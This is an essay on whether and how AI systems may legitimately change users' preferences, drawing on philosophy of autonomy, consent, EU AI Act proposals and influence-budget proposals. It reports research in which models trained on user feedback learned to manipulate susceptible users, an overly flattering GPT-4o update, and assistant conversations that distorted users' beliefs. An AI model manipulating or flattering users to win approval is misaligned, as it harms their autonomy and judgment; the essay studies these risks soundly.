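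Critics have questioned how much the relation can do without a theory of how people choose. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* points to an example by Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) in which the relation and their own model of choice give different guidance about welfare, and concludes that the relation is not completely free of modelling assumptions. A more basic worry is that people may make the same mistake under every condition, in which case a relation that never overrules choice would rank the mistaken choice as better.

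One reply is to measure how well people's lives are going and overrule their choices where necessary. A follow-up paper, *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), argues that this approach has serious conceptual difficulties, whether economists infer well-being from choices or try to measure it directly. Bernheim prefers to define welfare by choice. That definition gives the planner a reason to respect a person's choices without first finding out what she truly wants, but it doesn't tell the planner which choices to discard when they conflict.

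Discarding some choices could make the unanimity rule much more useful. If a designer excludes the refusals that Erin's illness causes, Erin wants treatment, and the assistant may persuade her. If the designer excludes the devotion that the cult produces in Frank, the assistant still leaves him alone. But a cult member could use the same procedure to discard ordinary Frank's refusals, blaming them on a shallow upbringing, and the assistant would then recruit him. Evidence that someone misread a form may give both sides a reason to discard her choice. But deciding that a choice resulted from manipulation requires a view about which influences are legitimate, and unanimity was appealing because the designer wouldn't need such a view.

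## Consent and preferences about one's own preferences

The unanimity rule would settle more cases if someone could discard some of the selves' objections, and the obvious person to do that is the one whose preferences are at stake. Alice can say she wants help losing her taste for burgers. Bob can say he doesn't want a news feed to change his politics. An assistant that followed these instructions could treat two people with the same scores differently if they asked for different things. The designer wouldn't need a view about burgers or conspiracy theories. She also wouldn't have to leave everyone's preferences alone, since many people want to change and go to teachers and therapists for help.

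### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known philosophical account of preferences about one's own preferences in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is for something such as a drug. A second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as a wish not to want the drug. Someone has a second-order volition when he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a "wanton".

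Lecture notes from MIT illustrate the distinction with two addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which wins. On Frankfurt's account, neither man's will is free. As notes from Pomona College explain, the unwilling addict doesn't have the will he wants, and the wanton has no second-order volitions for his will to conform to. A system that learned only from behaviour would see both men take the drug. It would have to ask them in order to learn that one wants to be rid of the craving.

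David George applied the idea to economics in *Preference Pollution* (2001), which argues that markets can give people desires they would rather not have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) applies it to AI and distinguishes two kinds of wish. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, now or in the future. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish to lose them. A *preference-change preference* is about how preferences are formed. Alice may want to lose her taste for fast food but still object if her assistant frightens her out of it.

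### Scoring the changes themselves

The model of Carroll and colleagues has no explicit meta-preferences, a limitation that they acknowledge, because its selves can't score changes from one self to another. One way to let them do so is to add a second term to each self's total:

Σₜ [R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + M_θ(θₜ, aₜ, θₜ₊₁)]

M_θ(θ′, a, θ″) is the number that self θ assigns to a move from self θ′ to self θ″ when the system takes action a. If M depends only on the resulting self θ″, it represents a meta-preference. If it also depends on the action, it can represent a preference about how the change is made.

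Preferences about one's own preferences can make a large difference in Diana's case. Suppose that tired Diana hates nudges but would love to be more energetic, so she adds 120 points for every step that leaves her energised. A nudge is now worth −100 + 120 = 20 to her, compared with 10 for being left alone. If energised Diana also likes being energised, both selves want the trainer to nudge her at every step, so the case is no longer ambiguous and even the unanimity rule recommends nudging. Natural Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist, so his case is unchanged and no longer matches Diana's.

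The result depends on how strongly Diana wants to be energised. If she added only 50 points for this, a nudge would be worth −50 and she would still refuse it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference, so the designer has to measure both on one scale. This is easier than comparing two selves, because one person in one frame of mind can say which of her wishes she would rather satisfy. But Franklin and colleagues also report that people often resolve such conflicts inconsistently, depending on circumstances and framing.

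The extra term makes the conflict worse for Bob, because natural Bob and influenced Bob already disagreed about what he should see and now also disagree about whether he should become a conspiracy theorist. Suppose natural Bob scores that conversion at −40 and influenced Bob scores it at 40. Constant influence over three steps involves only one conversion, since Bob remains influenced afterwards. Natural Bob's total for constant influence therefore falls from −300 to −340, and influenced Bob's rises from 300 to 340. Their totals for constant inaction stay at 30 and −300, respectively.

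The conflict would disappear if influenced Bob disliked his own conversion enough. Over three steps, constant influence gives him 600 points more than inaction, so he would have to score the conversion below −600 to prefer inaction. Over ten steps, the score would have to be below −2,000. This is a strong assumption, because a conspiracy theorist can regret that an algorithm led him to his views and still be glad that he has them.

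The designer must still choose an objective after adding the extra term. If she includes the person's frame of mind before and after each step in the state description, M becomes part of an ordinary reward function, and she can apply any of the eight objectives to the new totals. Real-time reward, for example, uses natural Bob's score for the conversion. Over three steps, constant influence then earns −140 + 100 + 100 = 60 and inaction earns 30, so the system still converts him.

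Erin and Frank can still have matching meta-preferences. Suppose Erin's illness convinces her that nothing is wrong, so while ill she has no wish to be well, just as ordinary Frank has no wish to be devoted. Once Erin has recovered and Frank has become devoted, each is glad of the change. If their wishes are also equally strong, a structural rule must again treat them alike. Meta-preferences distinguish Bob from Diana only because tired Diana shares a wish with her other self.

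### Whose permission the system needs

People don't normally state their wishes in numbers, so a designer might instead ask them which preference changes they permit. Natural Bob refuses to become a conspiracy theorist, but if he were one, he would want to be changed back. Influenced Bob would permit the change into a conspiracy theorist and refuse the change back. The changes the system may make therefore depend on which Bob the designer tells it to ask.

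| Whose permission the system needs | Changing natural Bob into influenced Bob | Changing influenced Bob into natural Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The self before the change | Refused | Refused |
| The self after the change | Given | Given |
| Both selves | Refused | Refused |
| Either self | Given | Given |

Requiring Bob's consent before a change protects whatever preferences he already has. If the system can ask afterwards instead, it can change his preferences in either direction, because the changed Bob will approve. Requiring consent both before and after amounts to the before-and-after test for nudges, which gives no verdict when the two answers conflict.

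The designer also has to decide what a refusal covers. If the system does nothing, influenced Bob turns back into natural Bob, and he refuses this change. If a refusal covers this change, the system has to keep showing him conspiracy content to prevent it. If a refusal covers only changes that the system actively causes, the system can leave him alone, but the designer then gives inaction the same special status that it has under the unanimity rule.

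### Watson's regress objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If having a craving isn't enough to make it represent what the addict really wants, Watson asked, why should having a wish to be rid of it be enough? The addict could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. A third-order desire might endorse the second-order one, but the same question would apply to it, so the series either never ends or stops at a level that nobody has justified.

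Frankfurt had already suggested in 1971 that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to a desire. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared this to checking a sum, where someone who sees no reason to doubt his answer can stop without being arbitrary. He later added that the person must be satisfied with the result, meaning that he has no active interest in changing it. Watson dropped the hierarchy and instead distinguished what a person values, or judges worthwhile, from what merely moves him. Michael Bratman appeals to long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons, since these policies help unify a person's life over time. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, considers some dilemmas in Frankfurt's original essay self-imposed.

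All these replies explain which of a person's conflicting desires counts as his own at a given time. They work fairly well for the unwilling addict, who is committed to giving up the drug and values a life without it. They help much less with Bob, because he can pass every test both before and after he is influenced. Natural Bob can wholeheartedly dislike conspiracy theories, while influenced Bob can embrace them just as wholeheartedly, judge that spreading them is worthwhile and plan his weekends around it.

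A system can also produce satisfaction. Alice's assistant soothed her until she had no interest in changing how she ate. Frankfurt accepted that how a person came to identify with his desires does not affect whether he acts freely on them. Bratman's account helps the designer a little more, because a sudden conversion disrupts natural Bob's plans. But recovering from an addiction or falling in love can disrupt a person's plans just as much.

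### Asking in advance

On Monday, when she feels energetic, Diana could tell her trainer to nudge her on Tuesday even if she is tired by then and tells it to stop. Many people would want the trainer to follow Monday's instruction. Under that rule, a person could authorise influence on her later self, and the later self couldn't cancel it.

Influenced Bob can use the same rule. He tells his news feed to keep showing him conspiracy content even if he loses interest and asks it to stop. Like Diana's request, his comes from the self that the influence produces, and it overrides the refusal of the self present at the time. The scores supporting the two requests are also identical. A designer who wants to honour Diana's request and ignore Bob's needs another reason, such as the view that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not.

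Philosophers call such requests Ulysses contracts. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore anything he says while the song lasts. Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), presented such self-binding as a rational strategy for people who know they will not always be rational. Alice's first request to her assistant, about burgers, was a Ulysses contract. Psychiatric patients with recurring illnesses sometimes write directives that ask for treatment even if they refuse it during a later episode.

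Erin could write one of these directives while she is well. The assistant could then persuade her to take her medicine without anyone having to classify her refusal as a symptom. Ordinary Frank would never sign a similar document about the cult, but devoted Frank gladly would. Directives therefore give the verdicts that many people want only if the designer collects Erin's after the assistant's influence has worked and Frank's before it has. If the designer asks both at the same stage, they give the same answer, just as they did when asked to judge the influence itself.

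Ulysses had an unusually good case for binding himself. He knew the song would cloud his judgment, its effect was brief, and he could expect to be grateful afterwards. His selves before and after the song agreed, and only the one in between objected. Parfit describes a harder case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke it.

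Unlike Ulysses, the older man is not under a spell. He may have become selfish, or he may have learned something about politics, and he may never thank his wife for keeping her promise. She may feel that the young man and the older man are different people and that she owes something to each. A rule that always enforces advance requests favors the young man's preferences, whatever changed the older man's mind.

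A designer could make advance requests revocable. The older Russian would then be free to change his mind, but the crew would also have to untie Ulysses when he begged them to. The designer could instead let each person choose whether a request should be revocable, but Diana would choose differently when energised than when tired.

### Asking afterwards

*Constructive Alignment* includes later approval in its proposed limits on AI influence. Its "reflective endorsement" constraint requires the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences, to stay below some threshold. Suppose we measure dissatisfaction as the gap between the actual total and the best available total, using the last self's scores. Then natural Bob is entirely satisfied after three steps of inaction, and influenced Bob is entirely satisfied after three steps of conspiracy content,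 so the constraint permits both policies.

The constraint rules out showing Bob the content twice and then stopping. The last self is then natural Bob, who values these events at −190 when he could have had 30, a shortfall of 220. But the system can remove the shortfall by showing him the content a third time, because natural Bob, who would have been dissatisfied, is then no longer the last self.

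*Constructive Alignment* calls this constraint a "meta-preference", a term it takes from Franklin and colleagues. They use the term for preferences that belong to the person, but in *Constructive Alignment* meta-preferences are limits that the framework imposes on every policy, whether or not the person has ever wanted them. The paper acknowledges that its list of these limits reflects normative choices and isn't uniquely correct.

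### How much a person can know and choose

A person can give informed consent only if she has some idea of what she is consenting to. Paul's *Transformative Experience* gives a reason to doubt that she always can. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, and personally transformative if it changes her central preferences. One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all become vampires and love it, and they tell her that she can't understand what it is like until she is one.

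Critics have replied that people can make reasonable choices about such experiences by relying on testimony and statistics. It is useful to know that nine converts in ten are happy, but the converts judge their happiness by standards they acquired through the change. Natural Bob already expects that people in influenced Bob's position would say they are happy if surveyed. Paul suggests that people may choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. This is a coherent reason, though natural Bob may not be curious about that. The problem is worst for large changes, where consent would matter most. It doesn't affect every kind of influence, since Diana, for example, already knows what a workout is like.

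Medical ethics offers a more practical standard. A patient's consent is valid if she has the relevant information, decides voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. Doctors use this standard every day, and an AI company could adapt it, but someone would have to decide what each condition requires.

A news feed could truthfully tell Bob both that most people who see its material say it opened their eyes and that most of their families are dismayed. Which facts are relevant to his consent depends on what matters to him, and his selves before and after the change disagree about that. Courts have asked what a reasonable patient would want to know, but this standard replaces Bob's judgment with someone else's.

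*Voluntariness.* Diana's trainer might ask her once whether it may nudge her, or it might ask twenty times until she gives in. Some pressure is compatible with a free choice, since friends plead with one another and people don't usually call that coercion. The designer has to say where acceptable persuasion ends, and that question is a large part of the disagreement over which preference changes are legitimate.

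Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person in England and Wales has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision. Under the Act, an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone lacks capacity. While ill, Erin may understand and remember everything her doctor tells her about relapses and still give it no weight. An assessor has to decide whether she is failing to weigh the information or weighing it differently from other people.

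One could let each person set her own standard for valid consent. Franklin and colleagues make a related point about theories that define people's idealised preferences as those they would have with full information, enough time and no pressure. They regard these requirements as meta-preferences themselves. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reject a requirement to be calm. But Erin's standard will probably validate her refusal if she sets it while she is ill, and probably won't if she sets it when she is well.

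### What users approve of and what they regret

Companies already collect one low-effort form of consent, the thumbs-up button. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how such approval relates to signs that an AI assistant has led users astray. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using language models to rate the transcripts so that researchers didn't have to read private chats.

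They looked for conversations that could *disempower* a user by distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgments with the assistant's, or leading her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

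These figures measure risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some had sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, and some ended relationships as a result. Most who had adopted such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

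To study the link with approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, but the share was well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values.

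The last result partly follows from the method, since the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. They also examined each conversation in isolation, so they never followed one user from approval to regret. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who press the button may be unusual, and the results may not hold for other assistants. The automated ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this still allows many disagreements. So the study gives good reason to doubt that approval shows an interaction was good for the user, but weaker evidence about how often the same person approves first and regrets later.

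Training on approval could reinforce this pattern. Developers train assistants using preference models, which predict which replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial prompts they wrote to invite disempowering replies. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and picked the one the model rated highest. This selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Although the developers had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it didn't reliably discourage disempowering ones.

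Raw feedback seems to be riskier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the reactions of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate those users into approving. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does. In a milder case with real users, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered people excessively. The company said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse.

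If a designer waited and used people's later judgment, that would help the users who regretted their messages but not those who kept believing in the conspiracies, since waiting would only have confirmed their approval. Sharma and colleagues count both groups as disempowered. They accept the first group's judgment and overrule the second's, because their definition also requires beliefs to be accurate. This seems right for someone who wrongly thinks that his family is spying on him. But the researchers set the standard of accuracy, and it wouldn't settle a case in which someone's values had changed and his beliefs were all true.

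### Whether the person's own answer makes the rule neutral

A defender of consent can reply that every rule needs information about what people want, and that needing it doesn't make a rule biased any more than needing votes makes an election biased. If Bob judges which changes are acceptable, the designer hasn't taken a side.

The reply works well when all of a person's selves agree about a change. In the revised example, both Dianas want her to be energised enough to accept the nudges, and neither could reasonably complain that the trainer did what they both wanted. The designer still assumes that people's wishes about their own preferences deserve authority. Some religious and moral traditions would deny this for some changes, but neither of Diana's selves does. If the change affects nobody else, the rule comes close to meeting the strict test of neutral reasons.

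Letting the person decide works much less well when the person's selves disagree. In Bob's case, the result depends on which self the system asks and when, so somebody has to specify this first. The designer no longer has to judge whether conspiracy theories are bad for Bob, but she has to judge which of his selves may speak for him.

A judgment about whose consent counts is still an improvement on a list of good preferences, because it is narrower and a company can publish and defend it. A sensible default might require permission for any change from a self that the system hasn't yet influenced, and let the person withdraw that permission at any time. This default protects natural Bob and ordinary Frank, and it frees the older Russian from his promise. But anyone who adopts it has also decided that it is acceptable to leave Erin ill if she first uses the assistant during an episode, and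 to untie Ulysses.

Many people will also have no settled view about how they want a system to change them. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research which found that people often form preferences while answering a question about them, so the wording affects the answer. A news feed could ask Bob whether he would like to explore a wider range of opinions, or whether it may change his political views. He might agree to the first and refuse the second, even if both questions describe the same feed. The company would then have influenced his consent by choosing the wording.

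## Rules about how preferences change, and who sets them

If a company words a question so that Bob will agree to be changed, most people would object to the method, whatever he ends up believing. This objection supports the more general view that how a preference change comes about determines whether it is legitimate. A designer who held this view could forbid lying and pressure without judging burgers, cults or conspiracy theories. Her rules would also use facts that the dynamic-reward model leaves out, so she could treat Bob and Diana differently even though their scores match.

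### Changes that people steer themselves

Nora Ammann has defended this view. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, starts from the claim that human values are malleable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, adds that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. It concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that locked Charlie into his unhealthy patterns of thought would violate the second requirement even if it never deceived him.

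Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and learns to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so anyone who objects only to Elsa's change must be objecting to the process. Ammann suggests that a process is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the better able she is to slow, stop or redirect it.

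A third character, Finley, starts with no opinion about jazz and becomes obsessed with it after a recommender system keeps serving videos about it. Finley never went looking for jazz, and the platform may have exploited compulsive habits, but nobody coerced Finley. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Most of recommender systems' influence is probably closer to Finley's case than to Elsa's, so the test is unlikely to settle the cases where designers would need it most.

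The ability to stop is also hard to define when the change affects whether the person wants to stop. Influenced Bob can close his news feed at any time, but he would rather keep watching. After weeks of listening, Daniel doesn't want to give up jazz either. Anyone who says that Bob lost control and Daniel kept it has to explain why only Bob's new reluctance to stop counts against the process that caused it.

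Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some changes that many people would welcome. Suppose pressing a button would make everyone peaceful. The standard forbids pressing it, because the people affected would have no part in directing the change. Ammann thinks giving up the standard would risk something much worse. She may be right, but a civilian in a war zone could reasonably rank peace above self-direction. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education, where children seldom direct the process.

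### What someone would think on learning the history

The philosopher John Christman's test of autonomy doesn't require people to have steered their own development. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the original version from 1991. On that version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

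In a later essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks whether a person would disavow a trait on learning how it developed. He imagines a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would reject her devotion on discovering this, her autonomy is in question. But autonomy doesn't require her to approve of that history. Christman allows that someone may think his upbringing was too strict and still accept the person he became.

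On a natural reading, the two versions disagree about Bob, because the later one moves authority from the self who undergoes the change to the self who results from it. Natural Bob would have resisted the conspiracy content if he had noticed what it was doing to him, so his new beliefs fail the 1991 test. Influenced Bob may learn exactly how the feed converted him and be grateful, in which case the beliefs pass the later test. Diana's enthusiasm for exercise also fails the 1991 test and passes the later one, because tired Diana would have resisted the nudges and energised Diana is glad of them.

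The later version can distinguish Bob from Diana if they react differently to what they learn. Perhaps influenced Bob prides himself on thinking independently, and would be disgusted to find that a company's software had picked his videos to keep him watching. Diana already knows that her trainer nudges her, and why. Bob's own standards then give the designer a reason to leave him alone. But that reason depends on Bob's pride, and another conspiracy theorist might not care how his videos were picked.

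Christman also disregards any reflection under influences that guarantee its result. His examples include intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits a person's opportunities to raise questions. He separately requires competence, which includes freedom from psychosis and other pathologies. These conditions could lead to the verdicts many people want for Erin and Frank. Erin's refusal might not count because of her illness, and devoted Frank's gratitude wouldn't count if the cult had made it impossible for him to consider leaving.

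But somebody has to judge which illnesses disqualify a refusal and which kinds of education distort reflection. A cult member could again blame ordinary Frank's refusals on his upbringing. Christman himself writes that the condition needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is systematically distorted.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, also finds it unclear how much alienation fails Christman's test, which requires only that the person not be "alienated" from the trait. If only deep alienation counts, almost anything short of a severe psychological breakdown passes. If mild alienation counts too, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid requiring. Many users of a news feed are probably in between, uneasy about their habits but not inclined to reject them.

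Quante also points out that an onlooker may have to imagine the reflection for the person, since the test covers people who never actually reflect. A company that applied the test to Bob would be that onlooker, predicting how he would feel about a history that its own product had created.

Asking Bob would give an actual answer instead of a prediction, but the question could change him again. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake her partner and weaken the relationship. An assistant that regularly asked people how they came by their religion or their friendships could likewise weaken those commitments without arguing against them.

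Some philosophers think a good history isn't enough for autonomy, and that a person who freely puts herself under someone else's command is not autonomous, however well she thought it over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) warns that this view threatens autonomy's claim to be value-neutral, because only some ways of life would then count as autonomous. Christman's test has no such restriction, so a nun who has taken a vow of obedience can pass it. Critics reply that a purely procedural account like Christman's can't explain why autonomy matters so much to people.

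### Deception and influence that bypasses reason

A regulator needs rules that are easier to apply. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the draft AI Act that prohibited "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive" techniques. The prohibition applied where these impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and so distorted their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, argued that the law should cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want now and so affect what they do much later.

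A ban on deception distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's if the conspiracy material is false and the nudges are honest. It does not protect Frank, whose assistant was as honest as Erin's. It may not protect Bob either, because a feed could turn him into a conspiracy theorist by showing him only true reports of government cover-ups. A rule against that would have to specify what counts as a fair selection of true information.

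Franklin, Tomei and Gorman draw on a definition of manipulation that adds secrecy. A system manipulates someone if it acts as though pursuing an incentive to change her intentionally and covertly. It acts covertly to the extent that she is unaware of the specific ways it is trying to change her. They concede that secrecy is only a rough guide. A guilt trip, for example, is manipulative even though people often recognise it while it is happening.

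A test of awareness can also be too broad. The three prefer a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers influence that works in ways the person is unlikely to notice. That could include therapy and novels, since few patients know how their therapy works and few readers could say how a novel changed what they care about. The definition therefore comes with a second test of whether the technique significantly reduces the person's capacity to act in accordance with her values. Bob acts on his values both before and after his conversion, so the result depends on which values the regulator has in mind.

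A stricter rule would forbid any influence that doesn't work by giving people reasons. This would prohibit much that most people accept. Exposure therapy treats a fear of dogs by keeping the patient near dogs until the fear fades. The patient often already knows that most dogs are harmless, so an argument wouldn't help. Aristotle thought that moral education should shape desires through habit, and *Constructive Alignment* traces this idea into modern accounts of schooling, which expect schools to cultivate fairness, self-control and tolerance. Small children practise sharing before they can follow an argument for it. Music also changes people without making an argument. Yet the rule would allow a two-hour conspiracy video made up almost entirely of arguments, because it doesn't require the arguments to be good.

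The obvious amendment is to allow non-rational influence that the person has agreed to on reflection, which would permit exposure therapy. The Parliament's text similarly exempted subliminal techniques used for approved therapeutic purposes if the person or a legal guardian gave specific informed consent. Somebody then has to approve those purposes, and Franklin, Tomei and Gorman warned that the European Medicines Agency did not regulate digital therapies.

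Consent doesn't explain why schools may shape children's characters, since the children never gave it. If their parents' consent is enough, then it is also acceptable for a cult to educate its members' children. Schools and cults also use some of the same techniques, such as repetition, group singing and praise. People who approve of these techniques in schools but object to them in cults are probably judging the results, at least in part.

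### A budget for influence

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a rule in *Constructive Alignment* that doesn't require anyone to classify methods. It limits how much a system may change a person. They call it "bounded influence", and it has four parts:

- The *reference policy*, π₀, represents how the person's preferences would have developed otherwise. It can be inaction, but it doesn't have to be.
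- The *distance*, d, measures how far apart two preference states are.
- The *cap*, δ_max, limits the distance at any one time.
- The *budget*, B, limits the total over the whole interaction.

To check a policy π, the designer works out the person's average preference state at each time t under π and under π₀, and measures the distance between them:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The policy passes if Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B.

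Suppose natural Bob and tired Diana have the value 0, their other selves have the value 1, and inaction is the reference policy. Under three steps of influence, each goes through the states 0, 1, 1 and 1, while inaction would have kept them at 0, so the distances add up to 3 for each. If the cap is 1, a budget of 3 permits constant influence on both, and a budget of 2 permits two steps on both. The rule treats both cases the same because the size of a change doesn't indicate whether it is for the better.

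A more detailed measure of preference change might help. Bob's conversion may affect his politics, his friendships and his trust in doctors, while a workout mostly affects how Diana feels that day. If the measure included these effects, a small budget could protect Bob and still permit Diana's nudges. But recovery may change what Erin cares about as much as the cult changes what Frank cares about. In that case, a budget small enough to keep Frank out of the cult would also prevent Erin's recovery.

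The choice of distance is the first value input. *Constructive Alignment* lists several options, and they can give different answers about which of two changes is larger. Suppose one change moves a single attitude by 3 units and another moves four attitudes by 1 unit each. Adding up the shifts gives 3 and 4, so the second change is larger. Straight-line distance gives √9 = 3 and √4 = 2, so the first is larger. Someone also has to decide how many units of musical taste equal one unit of religious belief. Without a weighting, persuading a woman to prefer folk to jazz could carry the same penalty as converting her to a new faith.

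The formula is also flawed because it compares average states. Suppose a person would otherwise stay at 0 on a political scale, and a feed pushes him to −1 or +1 with equal probability. His average position is still 0, so the measured distance is zero and the policy passes with any budget, although it is certain to change him. Measuring the average distance, instead of the distance between averages, would fix this.

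The cap limits how far the person is from the reference path at each moment, although Kanwal and Tran introduce it as a limit on the speed of change. A speed limit would compare each state with the one before it. With a cap of 0.5, a feed could move someone a full unit in one step, from +0.5 to −0.5, but a slow drift of 0.1 per step would break the limit at the sixth step.

The reference policy matters most for Bob and Diana. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison in education may be a human tutor. By analogy, one could compare Diana's trainer with a human trainer who nudges her at every step.

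| Policy over three steps | Total distance from inaction | Total distance from constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant influence | 3 | 0 |
| Constant inaction | 0 | 3 |

If the designer uses the first column for Bob and the second for Diana, a budget of zero makes the feed leave Bob alone and the trainer nudge Diana every time. The designer reached these verdicts, which may well be right, by deciding that a good trainer nudges reluctant clients and a good news feed doesn't convert its readers. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

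Finally, someone has to choose B. Because the budget adds up distances over time, a lasting change uses more of it than a brief one. A course that shifts a student by 0.1 for a hundred steps uses 10, while a craze that shifts him by 1 for five steps uses 5. This is sensible if the main worry is that systems will lock people in, but it penalizes the lasting effects that a teacher aims to have.

Kanwal and Tran use other constraints besides the budget. One, "epistemic integrity", forbids a system to increase, on average, the factual errors that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, and factual error seems a better reason to distinguish them than the size of the change. But the constraint wouldn't protect Frank from a cult that made no false factual claims. Another constraint limits conflict among a person's immediate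 wants, goals, identity and values. Influenced Bob may have no such conflict, though, and someone who is slowly giving up a prejudice may have a lot of it.

The constraints only narrow the choice of policy. Among the policies that satisfy them, the system chooses the one that maximises an estimate of the person's well-being. Kanwal and Tran define well-being to include objective dimensions of human flourishing as well as the satisfaction of preferences. They say they do not aim to guarantee neutrality.

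Influence budgets and bans on lying can still be neutral about content, but the reasons for them rest on value judgments that people can dispute. The case for a budget assumes that large changes caused by AI are worth preventing even when some of them are improvements, and recovered Erin could reject that assumption. She could also object to a ban on lying by saying that she would rather have been tricked into taking her medicine than left ill.

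### Who may set the rules

Designers are the obvious candidates to set these rules, because they understand the system and already make many of these choices when they decide how it presents information and frames options. But Carroll and colleagues expect companies to develop AI under economic incentives that will often conflict with users' well-being. A company that sells advertising would have a reason to set a large influence budget, though outsiders could at least object if the company had to publish it.

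Each person could instead set their own budget. Natural Bob would set his at zero and influenced Bob would raise it, so the designer would have to decide which Bob's setting to use, as she did with consent. Bob's choice also affects his family, who have to live with a conspiracy theorist, and his friends, who may pick up his views.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for a public procedure. They say preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, even one that serves a single person, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and the results vary with context. For many people, they also object to adding up preferences, because the total may not reflect what is valuable or acceptable, calculating the best policy is intractable, and people gain by misreporting what they want.

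They add that current methods don't separate people's overall preferences from their judgments about a particular norm. For example, a man might want his own news feed to be as gripping as possible and still judge that news feeds in general shouldn't keep people awake at night. Stakeholders would negotiate a separate standard for each role an AI system plays, so society wouldn't need to agree on one ranking of values.

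This approach suits changing preferences better than most. A news feed can easily change what Bob asks for, but changing his mind won't change a standard the public has agreed on. People can also accept the same standard for different reasons. Religious and secular parents might agree that an AI tutor shouldn't recruit pupils to a faith, because each group fears the other's influence.

One objection is that "agreed by all relevant stakeholders" leaves open how much agreement is needed and whose agreement counts. The stakeholders in a rule about persuasion include the cult's devoted members, its former members and their families, who are unlikely to agree. If agreement must be unanimous, there may be no standard. If a majority is enough, the minority lives under a rule it rejects. If only reasonable people count, someone has to decide who is reasonable.

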